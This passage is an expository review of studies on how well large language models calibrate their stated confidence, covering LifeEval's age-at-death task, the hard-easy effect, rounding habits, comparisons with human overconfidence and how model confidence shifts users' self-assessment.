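*Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (Kale, 2026) comes closest to a direct test. Kale asked GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and five smaller open models for their confidence before and after answering 1,800 questions in each of three areas: facts, logic and mathematics. In nearly every case, confidence was better calibrated after answering, although the improvement was usually modest. It was largest in mathematics, where on average the ECE of GPT-5.4 and Claude fell from 29 points to 21 and their AUROC rose from 0.61 to 0.77. Logic was a partial exception, because these two models' confidence separated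 right answers from wrong ones better before they answered.

Kale found the opposite of what one would expect from AFCE. Kale chose the questions so that neither right nor wrong answers made up more than 65%, so easy questions don't explain the result. The reason may be how much work an answer takes. A model that writes out a solution to a mathematical problem can run into a contradiction or a step it cannot complete, which is evidence about whether the result is right, while writing only "C" provides very little such evidence. When the answer is just a letter, answering adds bias but little information, so it makes sense to skip it. This would also explain why the improvement in Kale was smaller for factual questions, which need less working out. But the studies also differ in their models, their questions and the number of questions judged at once, so this explanation remains a guess.

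Training does not remove the advantage of judging afterward. In *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026), a small network learned to predict from the internal states of Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, whether the model's answers would be right. On two groups of questions, predictions made before the answer had ECEs of 12 and 27 points. Predictions made after it had ECEs of about 10 points on both, and a higher AUROC. But judging beforehand took 25 to 44 milliseconds, while writing the answer first took tens or hundreds of seconds. This speed is a practical reason to ask for an estimate in advance, even if the estimate is less accurate, for example when deciding whether to pass a question to a stronger model.

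Newer models also remain overconfident when they don't answer first. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) asked models from the GPT, Claude and Llama families to predict whether they would succeed at a task before attempting it. All of them overestimated their success, though among the Claude models, the more capable ones were less overconfident. Most of the models did better than chance at distinguishing tasks they would solve from tasks they would fail.

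*Blind Spots* (2026) found the same with longer tasks that a model carries out by typing commands into a computer. On the easier of two test sets, predicted success was 13 percentage points too high for GLM-5.2, a large Chinese model, and 38 points too high for the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B. On the harder set, all the models lowered their predictions, but by two or three points less than their success fell, so they were even more overconfident there. This is a weak form of the pattern that Xu and colleagues found in GPT-4o. The predictions were already too high on the easier set, but they fell nearly as much as success did.

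It may matter whether the model sees the questions. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) found that when models rated their own skill from only a description of a task, their ratings were comparatively unreliable predictors of how well they did. Performance varied widely even between tasks that used the same dataset. An estimate for a whole subject therefore can't replace one based on the particular questions, which is the kind AFCE provides.

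Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they reply, pose a further problem for the method because they can solve the questions in that reasoning before estimating their score. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* excluded such models from its single-step tasks unless the researchers could switch the reasoning off. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) instead told models "Do not solve it at all", which works only if the model complies. A fair repeat of AFCE on current models would need to check whether they had solved the questions before estimating, because otherwise it might compare two estimates that both come after an answer.

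## Guessing ages at death: a test with known probabilities

Xu and colleagues had to change the questions to make their quizzes harder, for example from college biology to expert chemistry, so a change in a model's confidence could come from the subject as well as the difficulty. Michael and colleagues, including Don Moore of Moore and Healy, designed a test that avoids this problem. In LifeEval, a model guesses how old a person will be at death and states the chance that the guess is close enough. The researchers vary the difficulty by changing how close the guess must be, and they calculate the true chance from official statistics.

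LifeEval is one of six question sets in a preregistered study, meaning the researchers committed to their main analyses in advance. They tested eleven models from 2024 and the first half of 2025, five of which they call reasoning models and six "chat" models.

### Results on the six sets

Michael and colleagues report that the models were on average 88% confident and 79% correct. Their results for each set, weighted by the number of questions, give about 81% and 72% instead. The gap is nine points either way, but it varied widely between sets. These are averages over the eleven models, calculated from the published results:

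| Set | Task | Questions | Confidence (%) | Accuracy (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSAT-AR | logic puzzles from the law school admission test | 86 | 84.0 | 58.6 | +25 |
| HaluEval | judging a supplied answer | 1,790 | 68.9 | 52.1 | +17 |
| BoolQ | true-or-false trivia | 2,503 | 92.4 | 82.0 | +10 |
| LifeEval | age at death | 751 | 60.6 | 53.4 | +7 |
| SciQ | science trivia | 995 | 91.0 | 96.2 | −5 |
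| SAT-EN | reading comprehension | 173 | 82.0 | 94.4 | −12 |

HaluEval does not really belong in this comparison, though the pattern looks like the hard-easy effect. The researchers supplied the answers, about half of them false, and told the model that it had given them itself. "Accuracy" is therefore 52% for every model, and a model that perfectly distinguished true answers from false ones would also average 52% confidence. The gap between confidence and accuracy on HaluEval measures how readily a model accepts an answer. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 96% confidence, while OpenAI's o3 averaged 54%.

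The average for the logic puzzles combines two very different groups of models. Four models solved 95% to 97% of the puzzles and were about 94% confident. The other seven solved 37% on average and were 78% confident, so almost all the overconfidence on this set came from the second group. The set is also small, because the researchers kept only the 86 questions, out of 230, to which every model gave a usable reply.

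Nor was every model overconfident. On the four sets of ordinary quiz questions, o3's confidence was 3 to 22 points below its accuracy.

### How LifeEval works

A LifeEval question gives a person's sex and the age they have reached. In Michael and colleagues' example, an American man has lived at least 25 years, and the model must estimate his age at death and its confidence that the estimate is within 5 years. The sample reply is an age of 78 with 35% confidence. Other questions use a margin of 1, 10 or 20 years.

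The true chance comes from the Social Security Administration's *Actuarial Life Table*, which lists for each age and sex the probability of dying within a year. Let q(i) be that probability at age i. For someone who has reached age a, the chance that a guess of k is within r years is:

true chance = sum over ages i from k − r to k + r of S(i) × q(i)

S(i) = (1 − q(a)) × (1 − q(a + 1)) × … × (1 − q(i − 1))

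S(i) is the chance of surviving from age a to age i, so each term in the sum is the chance of dying at exactly that age. The table also lists how many of 100,000 newborns are still alive at each age, which makes the calculation shorter. Of 97,963 men alive at 25, 64,379 reach 73 and 35,557 reach 84. This means 28,822 die at ages 73 to 83, so the guess of 78 has a 28,822 ÷ 97,963 = 29.4% chance of being within 5 years. The sample reply gave a 35% chance, so it is overconfident by 5.6 percentage points.

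The same man gives four questions of very different difficulty:

| Must be within | Ages at death that count | True chance for a guess of 78 | Best guess | True chance for the best guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 77–79 | 8.1% | 85 | 9.9% |
| 5 years | 73–83 | 29.4% | 85 | 34.7% |
| 10 years | 68–88 | 54.7% | 83 | 58.8% |
| 20 years | 58–98 | 85.8% | 77 | 86.0% |

The best guess for a narrow range is well above the man's life expectancy of 76, because early deaths lower the average while the most common ages at death are in the mid-80s. Michael and colleagues define a question's difficulty as one minus the true probability that the best guess is right, so the 5-year question has a difficulty of 65.3%. They compare a model's confidence with the true probability that its own guess is right, so a poor guess doesn't count as overconfidence if the model lowers its confidence to match.

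The formula counts whole years of age, so "within 1 year" of 78 covers deaths at 77, 78 and 79. If it instead means within a year of the man's 78th birthday, it covers only two years, and the chance falls from 8.1% to 5.3%. The choice matters much less for the wider ranges.

### How far confidence followed the true chance

When the guess had to be within 1 year, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, but the true chance was 9.6%. When it had to be within 20 years, their average confidence was 80.5% and the true chance was 92.0%. Confidence therefore rose by 46.3 percentage points, 0.56 times the 82.4-point rise in the true chance.

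One can express this in the terms of Moore and Healy's model, in which an estimate falls between a prior expectation and the evidence. A straight line through the two pairs of averages is:

confidence = 0.44 × 66% + 0.56 × true chance

On average, the models behaved as if they started from 66% and moved a little over halfway toward the right answer. If so, they would be overconfident when the true chance is below 66% and underconfident when it is above. But this pattern is calculated from only two averages, and a line can be drawn through any two points, so it is not evidence that the relationship is linear or that the models have a prior expectation of 66%.

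The average also describes few individual models well. For each model, Michael and colleagues calculated a hard-easy coefficient, the number of points overconfidence rises for each additional point of difficulty. If a model makes good guesses, a coefficient of 0 means its confidence fully follows the true chance, and a coefficient of 1 means its confidence does not respond to difficulty at all. The last column of the table below gives the share of replies with strong signs that the model had used the life table itself.

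| Model | Label in the study | Hard-easy coefficient | Average confidence (%) | Multiples of 5 (%) | Logic puzzles solved (%) | Signs of the life table (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | reasoning | 0.05 | 57 | 29 | 95 | 72 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | reasoning | 0.09 | 53 | 18 | 97 | 71 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | reasoning | 0.18 | 53 | 90 | 42 | 0 |
| o3 | reasoning | 0.19 | 54 | 70 | 97 | 50 |
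| Gemini 2.5 Flash | chat | 0.19 | 64 | 49 | 97 | 35 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | reasoning | 0.33 | 50 | 99 | 45 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | chat | 0.60 | 60 | 100 | 36 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | chat | 0.78 | 64 | 100 | 35 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | chat | 0.87 | 72 | 99 | 38 | 7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | chat | 0.94 | 60 | 100 | 34 | 10 |
| Claude Haiku 3 | chat | 1.00 | 80 | 100 | 29 | 0 |

Claude Haiku 3 averaged 80% confidence, and its confidence did not fall overall as the questions got harder. It still showed the human pattern, as did Llama-3.2-90B, which estimated eight out of ten on nearly every quiz.

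### Reasoning models and chat models

The average hard-easy coefficient was 0.168 for the reasoning models and 0.732 for the chat models. The correlation between stated confidence and true chance was 0.94 for the reasoning models and 0.48 for the chat models. The two statistics measure different faults. A model whose stated confidence was always halfway between the true chance and 66% would have a coefficient of about 0.5 but a correlation of 1, and a user could correct its figures with simple arithmetic. The chat models' correlation of 0.48 means that they often gave higher confidence to a less likely guess, which simple arithmetic cannot correct.

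The difference between the groups is large, but it may not come from reasoning. Results on the logic puzzles suggest that the "chat" and "reasoning" labels do not match what the models did. Gemini 2.5 Flash, labeled a chat model, solved as many puzzles as the best reasoning models and had a similar coefficient. Without it, the chat models' average coefficient would be 0.84. The two Claude Sonnet models, which can run with or without a long chain of reasoning, solved fewer than half the puzzles, so they probably ran without one. Yet their coefficients were much lower than those of most chat models.

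A low coefficient therefore does not seem to require a long chain of reasoning. The reasoning models were also mostly newer and stronger, and all eleven models wrote a short explanation before each guess. To find out whether more reasoning improves calibration, researchers would have to vary the amount of reasoning within the same model.

### Life tables in the training text

The life tables are public, so the models may have seen them in training. To see how much this mattered, Michael and colleagues searched the models' explanations for relevant keywords and found them in 76% of replies. Many of these replies mentioned life tables only in general terms, so the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4 judge each reply for evidence of specific figures from the table. It found strong evidence in 22% of replies and weak evidence in another 27%.

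The two models with the lowest coefficients, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were also the two that most often showed strong evidence. A model that has memorized the table can calculate the chance much as the researchers did, so its good calibration gives little indication of how it would judge answers when it could not calculate the chance.

When the researchers kept only replies without such evidence, the average coefficients hardly changed, at 0.197 for reasoning models and 0.728 for chat models. But this left only 35 to 45 of the 751 questions for each of DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, and o3's coefficient rose from 0.19 to 0.41. Claude Sonnet 3.7 provides better evidence, because 692 of its replies showed no signs of the table and its coefficient on those was still 0.18. However, a judge that reads explanations can detect the table only when a model mentions its figures.

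Even if a model hasn't memorized mortality figures, LifeEval measures something different from a quiz. Nobody can know when an unnamed man of 25 will die, so the model has to estimate how often people die at certain ages, whereas on a trivia question it has to judge whether its own answer is wrong. A model that has learned a lot about mortality could therefore do well on LifeEval and still be unable to detect its own errors. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that results from such an unusual task may not generalize.

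### Would any noisy judge show the same effect?

Michael and colleagues attribute the hard-easy effect to noise in confidence and see its presence in models as a parallel with human judgment. Psychologists have long disputed what the effect shows even in people. The psychologist Edgar Merkle, in *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, argues that it shows nothing about how a judge arrives at confidence, because nearly every judge will display it. The proof starts from the definition of overconfidence as confidence minus accuracy. Across a series of tests:

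covariance(accuracy, overconfidence) = covariance(accuracy, confidence) − variance(accuracy)

The hard-easy effect appears whenever confidence rises by less than one point for each point of accuracy. A student who clicks through an experiment at random meets this condition, because random confidence has no relationship with accuracy. A perfect judge also meets it. Suppose that someone has a 70% chance of being right on every question and always says 70%. By luck, they will get nine right on some ten-question tests and look underconfident, and get five right on others and look overconfident.

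Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, estimated how much of the human effect comes from such artifacts. They reviewed studies in which people chose between two answers and stated their confidence. For each additional point of accuracy, overconfidence fell by 0.72 points on questions that experimenters had selected and by 0.53 on questions drawn at random from a defined class. In their own laboratory's data, this drop was 0.63 points. It shrank to 0.20 and was no longer statistically significant after they corrected for luck in test scores and for errors at the ends of the scale, which can go in only one direction. They warn that the corrections rest on assumptions whose errors may add up.

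LifeEval avoids the first of these artifacts. Michael and colleagues originally planned to score each guess as a hit or a miss, but switched to using its true chance of being a hit, taken from the life table. This removes luck from the score, so a perfect judge would have a coefficient of zero on LifeEval.

The ends of the scale cannot explain much of the models' overconfidence either. Juslin and colleagues estimate that people's random errors in stating confidence have a standard deviation of about 14 points. If a model made normally distributed errors of that size around a true chance of 9.6%, and wrote 0% whenever the result was negative, its average confidence would be about 12%, whereas the models' actual average was 34%.

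Random error in the stated figures is not enough to explain the rest of the effect. How the judgments are grouped matters here, as it did for Erev and colleagues. LifeEval groups them by the true chance, so errors that are as likely to be too high as too low cancel out. If the true chance is 10% and a model writes 5% half the time and 15% the other half, it is right on average. Something must have pulled the models' figures toward the middle, and there are at least two possible causes.

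The hard-easy effect in language models could have two explanations. The first is the mechanism in Moore and Healy's model, in which a language model with imprecise information about death rates may sensibly keep its estimate near a typical value. The second is habit, since a language model may tend to write "80%" whether the range is one year or twenty. Both make confidence respond too little to difficulty, so the hard-easy effect alone cannot show which explanation is right, or that people and language models share a mechanism.

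A model that hedges sensibly around a realistic starting point should have about the right average confidence. The reasoning models fit this, averaging 53.5% confidence against a true chance of 54.2%. The chat models averaged 66.5% against 52.8%, so they must have had too high a starting point or some other upward bias. Researchers could test whether uncertainty about death rates explains the hedging by including the life table in the prompt. If confidence still responded too little, that uncertainty could not be the reason.

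Michael and colleagues did not give LifeEval to people, so their comparison relies on earlier studies of other tasks. In *Confidence biases and learning among intuitive Bayesians* (2017), people attempted one task at three levels of difficulty. They underestimated their chances of passing the easy first level, which 87% of them passed, and overestimated their chances at the two harder levels. The models show the same pattern, but comparing the size of the effect is risky. The chat models' 0.73 almost equals the 0.72 for people on selected questions, but that human figure includes luck and other artifacts. The corrected human figure of 0.20 is closer to the reasoning models' 0.17, although it comes from a different task and a scale that starts at 50%.

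### Round numbers

On LifeEval, 91% of the confidence figures from chat models were multiples of five, compared with 61% for reasoning models. *Tail and Center Rounding of Probabilistic Expectations* (Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari, 2018) found that survey respondents also favor multiples of 5 and 10 when they state the chance of future events. Michael and colleagues think the models are imitating people when they round.

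They also describe the reasoning models' figures as more nuanced, but results on the other question sets suggest that this depends on the task. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a multiple of five in only 18% of its LifeEval replies but in all of its HaluEval replies. For DeepSeek-R1, the shares were 29% and 99%. The two models probably gave precise figures on LifeEval because they could calculate them from death rates. On HaluEval, where they had to judge whether an answer was true, they rounded as much as the other models.

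Newer models still round their confidence figures. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models for their confidence on knowledge, mathematics and common misconceptions. GPT-5.2 gave multiples of five 94.2% of the time, and Gemini 3.1 Pro 96.5%. On a scale from 0 to 73, where multiples of five have no special meaning, the shares were still 77% and 82%. On a scale from 3 to 38, all six models still favored multiples of five, and between 9% and 21% of their figures were well outside the permitted range.

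Dai and Wang suggest that models write these numbers because they are common in training text. This is compatible with models imitating people, since people wrote most of that text. For GPT-4o and the two Llama models, Michael and colleagues found that fewer than 1% of token probabilities were multiples of five, so the rounding seems to happen when a model puts its confidence into words.

Rounding to the nearest five changes a figure by at most 2.5 points, so it cannot explain a 25-point error on the 1-year questions. Relying on a few figures causes larger errors. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote "100" for 68% of the questions and was right on only 79% of those. Dai and Wang recommend a scale from 0 to 20, on which confidence separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better in every model they tried. But they counted only figures above 90% or 95% of the scale as high confidence. Changing the scale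 changes which figures pass that threshold, so some of the improvement may come from the scoring.

### Two errors in one number

Michael and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only item confidence, which cannot distinguish overestimation from overprecision. LifeEval still offers some evidence, because its four ranges together show how a model spreads probability over possible ages. On average, the models put 34% of the probability within 1 year of their guess, which was far too much, and nearly 20% more than 20 years away from it, where the true figure was 8%. Simple overprecision would explain the first error but not the second, because it would make the whole distribution too narrow. Moore and Healy had found no method that made people underprecise, but the models were underprecise on the 20-year questions. One explanation is that the models chose a plausible percentage for each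 question separately instead of working from a single distribution.

*Overconfidence in people and LLMs* (Moore, 2026) describes a more direct test, in which people and models report a whole probability distribution. The study measures certainty by the mean absolute deviation, the average distance of the possible values from the mean. A judge is overprecise if the distribution they report has a smaller mean absolute deviation than the true one. This measure doesn't depend on where the distribution is centered, so it can be used to identify a judge who is too sure of having done badly.

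## The same reasoning questions put to people and to five models

Michael and colleagues had to take their human figures from earlier studies of other tasks. In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) put the same yes-or-no questions to people, three OpenAI models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and o1) and two small Meta models (Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B). All five models were available by the end of 2024, and o1 was OpenAI's first reasoning model.

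The study reports that the models were far more overconfident than people, and that the models' overconfidence grew as they became less sure, while people's shrank. Sun and colleagues interpret the growth as a strong Dunning-Kruger effect, after Kruger and Dunning's finding that the weakest performers overestimate themselves most. The difference in average overconfidence is convincing, but the Dunning-Kruger interpretation is unconvincing because most of the pattern comes from the narrow range of confidence figures that the models use.

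### Questions built from a database

Sun and colleagues wanted questions that the models were unlikely to have seen in training, so they generated them with the method from *Drowzee* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024). The method takes facts such as "Haruki Murakami was influenced by Richard Brautigan" from Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia, and uses logical rules to derive new statements from them. One rule reverses a relation, which gives "Richard Brautigan influenced Haruki Murakami". Others combine several facts, for example to work out whether James Cameron released a film while Barack Obama was president. The program then turns each statement into a question, and the rules determine the answer.

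The 10,000 questions are split evenly across ten subjects and five types of reasoning. Many of the underlying facts were probably in the models' training data, so the questions were new mainly in how they combined those facts.

If the program's answer is wrong, a model that answers correctly is marked wrong and looks overconfident. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, the answer counted as correct for whether Crohn's disease and Huntington's disease could share similar symptoms is "yes", which a doctor might dispute. Sun and colleagues had GPT-4o write the questions in natural English, and their instructions suggested rewording "same_instance_of" as "is identical to". Two rivers are instances of the same thing but aren't identical, so this rewording could make a true statement false.

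For the human experiment, Sun and colleagues checked 2,000 of the questions by hand to make sure they were unambiguous. o1 got 81% of these right, compared with 73% of the full set, and GPT-4o got 68%, compared with 63%. Faulty questions may therefore account for some of the overconfidence on the full set, where it ranged from 22 to 59 points. The checked questions may also just be easier.

### Average confidence

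The models had to reason step by step, choose "yes" or "no", list the facts they had used, and then state the probability that their answer was correct. Sun and colleagues recruited the human participants through the website Prolific in January 2025. Each participant answered ten questions and rated their confidence from 0 to 100.

The payment rule rewarded people for reporting their confidence honestly. A computer drew a random number from 0 to 100. When the number was below the person's stated confidence, they won a prize if their answer was right. Otherwise, the number was their percentage chance of winning the prize. Someone with a 60% chance of being right would lower their chance of winning by stating 90%. If the number were 80, for example, they would have a 60% chance of winning instead of an 80% chance.

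These are the results on the 2,000 checked questions:

| Judge | Correct (%) | Average confidence (%) | Overconfidence (points) | Standard deviation of confidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 66 | 70 | 4 | 20.3 |
| o1 | 81 | 96 | 15 | 4.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62 | 85 | 24 | 11.3 |
| GPT-4o | 68 | 94 | 26 | 5.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 62 | 95 | 33 | 7.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 35 | 95 | 60 | 4.3 |

GPT-4o and the Llama models were about as accurate as people but much more confident. Four of the five models averaged between 94% and 96% confidence, although their accuracy ranged from 35% to 81%.

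GPT-3.5's result is hard to interpret because it is worse than the 50% expected from guessing. Its accuracy on the full set was 35% in each of six runs, so bad luck cannot be the reason. A model that usually answers "no" would score this badly if the right answer was usually "yes", but Sun and colleagues do not explain the result.

The researchers excluded people who gave a confidence below 50% on half or more of their questions. This is reasonable, because anyone who thinks a yes-or-no answer is probably wrong should choose the other one. The averages for the ten rounds imply that people were overconfident by about 3 points with this exclusion and about 1 point without it. Both figures are far below those of the models.

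However, people were not well calibrated on every kind of answer. They rated nearly 35% of their answers as a coin toss, and 54% of those were right. These figures imply that their confidence in the remaining answers averaged about 81%, while about 72% of those answers were right.

### How accuracy changed with confidence

Sun and colleagues then fitted a straight line to each judge's answers:

expected accuracy = accuracy at full confidence + slope × (confidence − 100%)

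| Judge | Accuracy at 100% confidence (%) | Slope | Accuracy at 90% confidence (%) | Correlation of confidence with being right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 81 | 0.52 | 76 | 0.22 |
| o1 | 92 | 2.61 | 66 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84 | 1.55 | 69 | 0.33 |
| GPT-4o | 84 | 2.65 | 58 | 0.30 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 64 | 0.42 | 60 | 0.05 |
| GPT-3.5 | 42 | 1.49 | 27 | 0.14 |

The fourth column is calculated from the equation, and the correlations are the square roots of the published R² values. When people were completely certain, they were right 81% of the time, so they were about as overconfident as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. When confidence fell by 10 points, accuracy fell by about 26 points for GPT-4o and o1 but by 5 for people. GPT-4o's overconfidence therefore rose from 16 points when it was certain to 32 when it was 90% sure.

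Medical researchers use the same slope to check predictions about patients. The review *Natural language processing in low back pain and spine diseases* explains that predictions are too moderate when the slope is above 1 and too extreme when it is below 1. In this sense, GPT-4o's confidence varied too little and people's varied too much. The slope does not show whether confidence is right on average, since a judge who is always 20 points too confident can have a slope of 1. Even so, *The calibration slope does not necessarily measure calibration* (Stevens and Poppe, 2018) found that 30 of 40 medical papers interpreted it as a measure of calibration.

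The human slope has at least two ordinary explanations. First, random error in reported confidence flattens the line when researchers group answers by confidence, as Erev and colleagues showed. Second, a guess on a yes-or-no question is right half the time, so people who say "50%" can hardly be overconfident. The models rarely gave figures that low.

### A narrow band makes the slope steep

A judge's slope depends on how much their confidence varies as well as on what they know. Suppose someone sorts their answers into two piles, one 80% right and the other 55% right. If they say "100%" for the better pile and "50%" for the worse one, their slope is 25 ÷ 50 = 0.5, about the same as people's. If they say "100%" and "90%", it is 25 ÷ 10 = 2.5, about the same as GPT-4o's. They distinguish good answers from bad ones equally well in both cases.

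In general, the slope of a fitted line is:

slope = correlation × (standard deviation of correctness ÷ standard deviation of confidence)

Correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so its standard deviation was similar for people and GPT-4o. But people's confidence varied 3.6 times as much as GPT-4o's. If GPT-4o's and o1's confidence had varied as much as people's, with the same correlations, their slopes would have been about 0.7 and 0.6. The narrow range of the models' confidence therefore explains most of the difference between their slopes and the human slope of 0.52. The rest is mostly due to the models' higher correlations: their confidence predicted which answers were right slightly better than people's did.

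The comparison of correlations is somewhat unfair to people because the human figure combines answers from more than 500 people. They may have used the scale differently, which lowers the correlation, so an individual's confidence may be more informative than 0.22 suggests. Steyvers and Peters cite an earlier comparison in which people and models were both overconfident, but their confidence was similarly informative about accuracy.

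Another measure in Sun and colleagues' supplement confirms the effect of the narrow band. The models also gave separate probabilities that their facts and their reasoning were correct, and the researchers multiplied the two. For GPT-4o on the full set, this product varied more than the stated confidence in the answer (a standard deviation of 8.3 points instead of 5.3). Its correlation with being right was almost the same (0.26 instead of 0.27), but the slope fell from 2.57 to 1.54. For o1, the correlation rose slightly while the slope fell from 2.77 to 1.64.

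A yes-or-no answer can be right even if the facts or reasoning behind it are wrong, so confidence in the answer should normally be higher than this product. The models' stated confidence was higher, but Sun and colleagues see this as an error of logic.

In the second experiment, GPT-4o, o1 and Llama 3.1 gave a confidence of 90% or less for about 36% of the answers, and about 51% of those were right. Above 90%, about 78% were right. People called a similar share of their answers a coin toss, and were right on those about as often as the models were at 90% or below. So these models could pick out answers that were little better than guesses, but they still gave them confidence figures that most users would read as fairly sure.

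Newer models' confidence figures also fall within a narrow range. Dai and Wang tested six models and found that each model's three most common figures made up 78% to 92% of its replies. The middle 90% of GPT-5.2's figures covered only about 12 points of the 100-point scale. Yet its AUROC was 0.88, so confidence can separate right answers from wrong ones well even within a narrow range. When Dai and Wang asked for figures between 60 and 100, the models' figures clustered more tightly near the top instead of spreading over the new range.

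Some small models hardly vary their confidence. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) tested seven models about the same size as the two Llama models here. Six of them gave at least 95% confidence in more than 87% of their usable replies, although the models contained information that could have distinguished one question from another. This resembles the result for Llama 3.2, whose confidence was almost unrelated to whether it was right.

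### Is this the Dunning-Kruger effect?

Sun and colleagues suggest that the slopes are steep because a model chooses the answer that best fits its training data and judges its accuracy from the same data, so it cannot detect what the data left out. A person who sees the name of a Roman emperor, by contrast, may realize that they know little about Roman history.

This is a possible reason for overconfidence, but the slope is not evidence for it. If the models were less aware than people of the limits of their knowledge, their confidence should have been worse at predicting which answers were wrong. For GPT-4o, o1 and Llama 3.1, it predicted this at least as well as people's pooled confidence did.

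The Dunning-Kruger effect is a difference between more and less skilled judges, whereas the slope compares one judge's surer and less sure answers. Sun and colleagues conclude that the effect is stronger in GPT-4o and o1 than in the less accurate models. If so, the most skilled judges would show the effect most, which is the reverse of what Kruger and Dunning found.

Comparing the models with each other does produce the familiar graph, in which the least accurate are the most overconfident. GPT-3.5 is the most overconfident and o1 the least. But nearly every model is about 95% confident, so the least accurate one would be the most overconfident even if no model could assess its own accuracy.

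Ghosh and Panday (2026), in *The Dunning-Kruger Effect in Large Language Models*, make this comparison with newer models, and *Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025) makes it for programming questions. In Ghosh and Panday, the pattern of less accurate models being more overconfident depends on one model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, which was 96% confident and 23% correct. It got only 7% right on a four-option test where guessing would give 25%, which suggests a fault in the scoring. Among the other three models, the most accurate, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was overconfident by 19 points, while the less accurate Claude Haiku 4.5 was overconfident by 11.

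Ghosh and Panday also appear to have made errors in recording confidence. They report that Claude Haiku 4.5's confidence averaged 86% with a standard deviation of 41 points, but figures between 0 and 100 with that average cannot have a standard deviation above 35.

*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a larger comparison of 15 leading models, found that the most accurate one was not the best calibrated.

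Sun and colleagues' questions cover ten subjects, so researchers could use them for a better test by checking whether each model is worst at judging its own answers in the subjects it knows least about.

### Do people and models doubt the same questions?

The correlation between people's confidence and the models' confidence was only 0.08. Sun and colleagues conclude that people and models are unsure about different questions.

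The paper describes the 0.08 correlation between people's and models' confidence as a correlation between averages, but it probably compares single answers. The same table marks a correlation of 0.03 as significant at the 0.1% level, which would take more than 9,000 data points, although there were only 2,000 questions. One person's confidence depends on what that person happens to know and how they use the scale, so it would correlate weakly with almost anything. Interpreting the 0.08 would require knowing how strongly two people's confidence correlates on the same question. People and models tended slightly to get the same questions right, with a correlation of 0.18, though faulty questions could also cause this.

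The low figure of 0.08 matters to someone asking a model for help, even if it understates how much people and models agree. When people's confidence was in the lower half, they were right 54% of the time, while the models were right on about 66% of the same questions. When their confidence was in the upper half, people were right about 72% of the time and the models about 71%. People could therefore gain from a model's answer mainly when they were unsure.

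### How a model's answer changes people's confidence

In the second experiment, 1,161 people answered ten questions each and could then revise their answers and confidence. One group got no help. Another saw an answer from GPT-4o, o1 or Llama 3.1, and a third also saw the model's stated confidence.

| Group | Correct before (%) | Correct after (%) | Confidence before (%) | Confidence after (%) | Overconfidence after (points) |
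|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 64.8 | 65.2 | 68.1 | 69.2 | 4.0 |
| Model's answer | 63.0 | 69.0 | 66.7 | 77.7 | 8.7 |
| Answer and confidence | 62.4 | 69.9 | 68.5 | 84.5 | 14.6 |

Compared with no help, seeing the model's answer raised accuracy by 5.6 points and overconfidence by 4.2 points. Seeing the model's confidence as well raised accuracy by 7.1 points and overconfidence by 7.6 points. Between the two kinds of help, only the difference in overconfidence was statistically significant. In a wider review, Koch (2026) similarly finds that using language models can improve people's work while making them worse at judging their own ability.

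Help from a model did the most harm when the person was unsure and the model's confidence was 90% or less. The fitted effects imply that in these cases accuracy fell by about 3 or 4 points, while overconfidence rose by 19 points for people who saw only the model's answer and 23 points for those who also saw its confidence. The models' answers were right only half the time in these cases, but people got no feedback that could have shown them this.

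Whether the gain in accuracy is worth the added overconfidence depends on how people act on their confidence. Sun and colleagues analyze this with a model in which someone decides how much effort to put into a project that pays off only if their answer is right. In a simple version, effort e earns e if the answer is right and always costs e² ÷ 2. People then choose an effort equal to their confidence, and their average payoff is:

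payoff = (accuracy² − overconfidence²) ÷ 2

With the group averages from the table, this gives 0.212 without help and 0.234 with either kind of help, so people benefit from help despite being more overconfident. But Sun and colleagues show that if effort responds strongly enough to confidence, the extra overconfidence can harm people more than the extra accuracy helps them.

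## Estimates before and after the task: sketches, trivia and forecasts

Sun and colleagues asked people and models how sure they were of one answer at a time. Cash and colleagues also asked how many answers in a whole set were right, and in three of their five studies they asked this both before and after the task. Between November 2023 and March 2025 they compared people with the free versions of ChatGPT, Google's Bard (later renamed Gemini) and two Claude models, Sonnet and Haiku.

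The best-known conclusion of this research is that people adjust their estimates after doing a task and models do not. Bittel wrote in Carnegie Mellon University's press release, *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, that "only the humans appeared able to adjust expectations". The results of a game of guessing what sketches depict support this conclusion. The results of the two trivia quizzes mostly do not, because people's estimates were no more accurate after one quiz than before it, while Claude Haiku's improved after both.

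### Why estimates should improve afterward

Someone who has just taken a test knows things they did not know beforehand, such as how often they had to guess. Koriat's mnemonic cues come from this kind of experience. If chatbots lack these cues, as Cash and colleagues think, doing a task should improve people's estimates but not the chatbots'.

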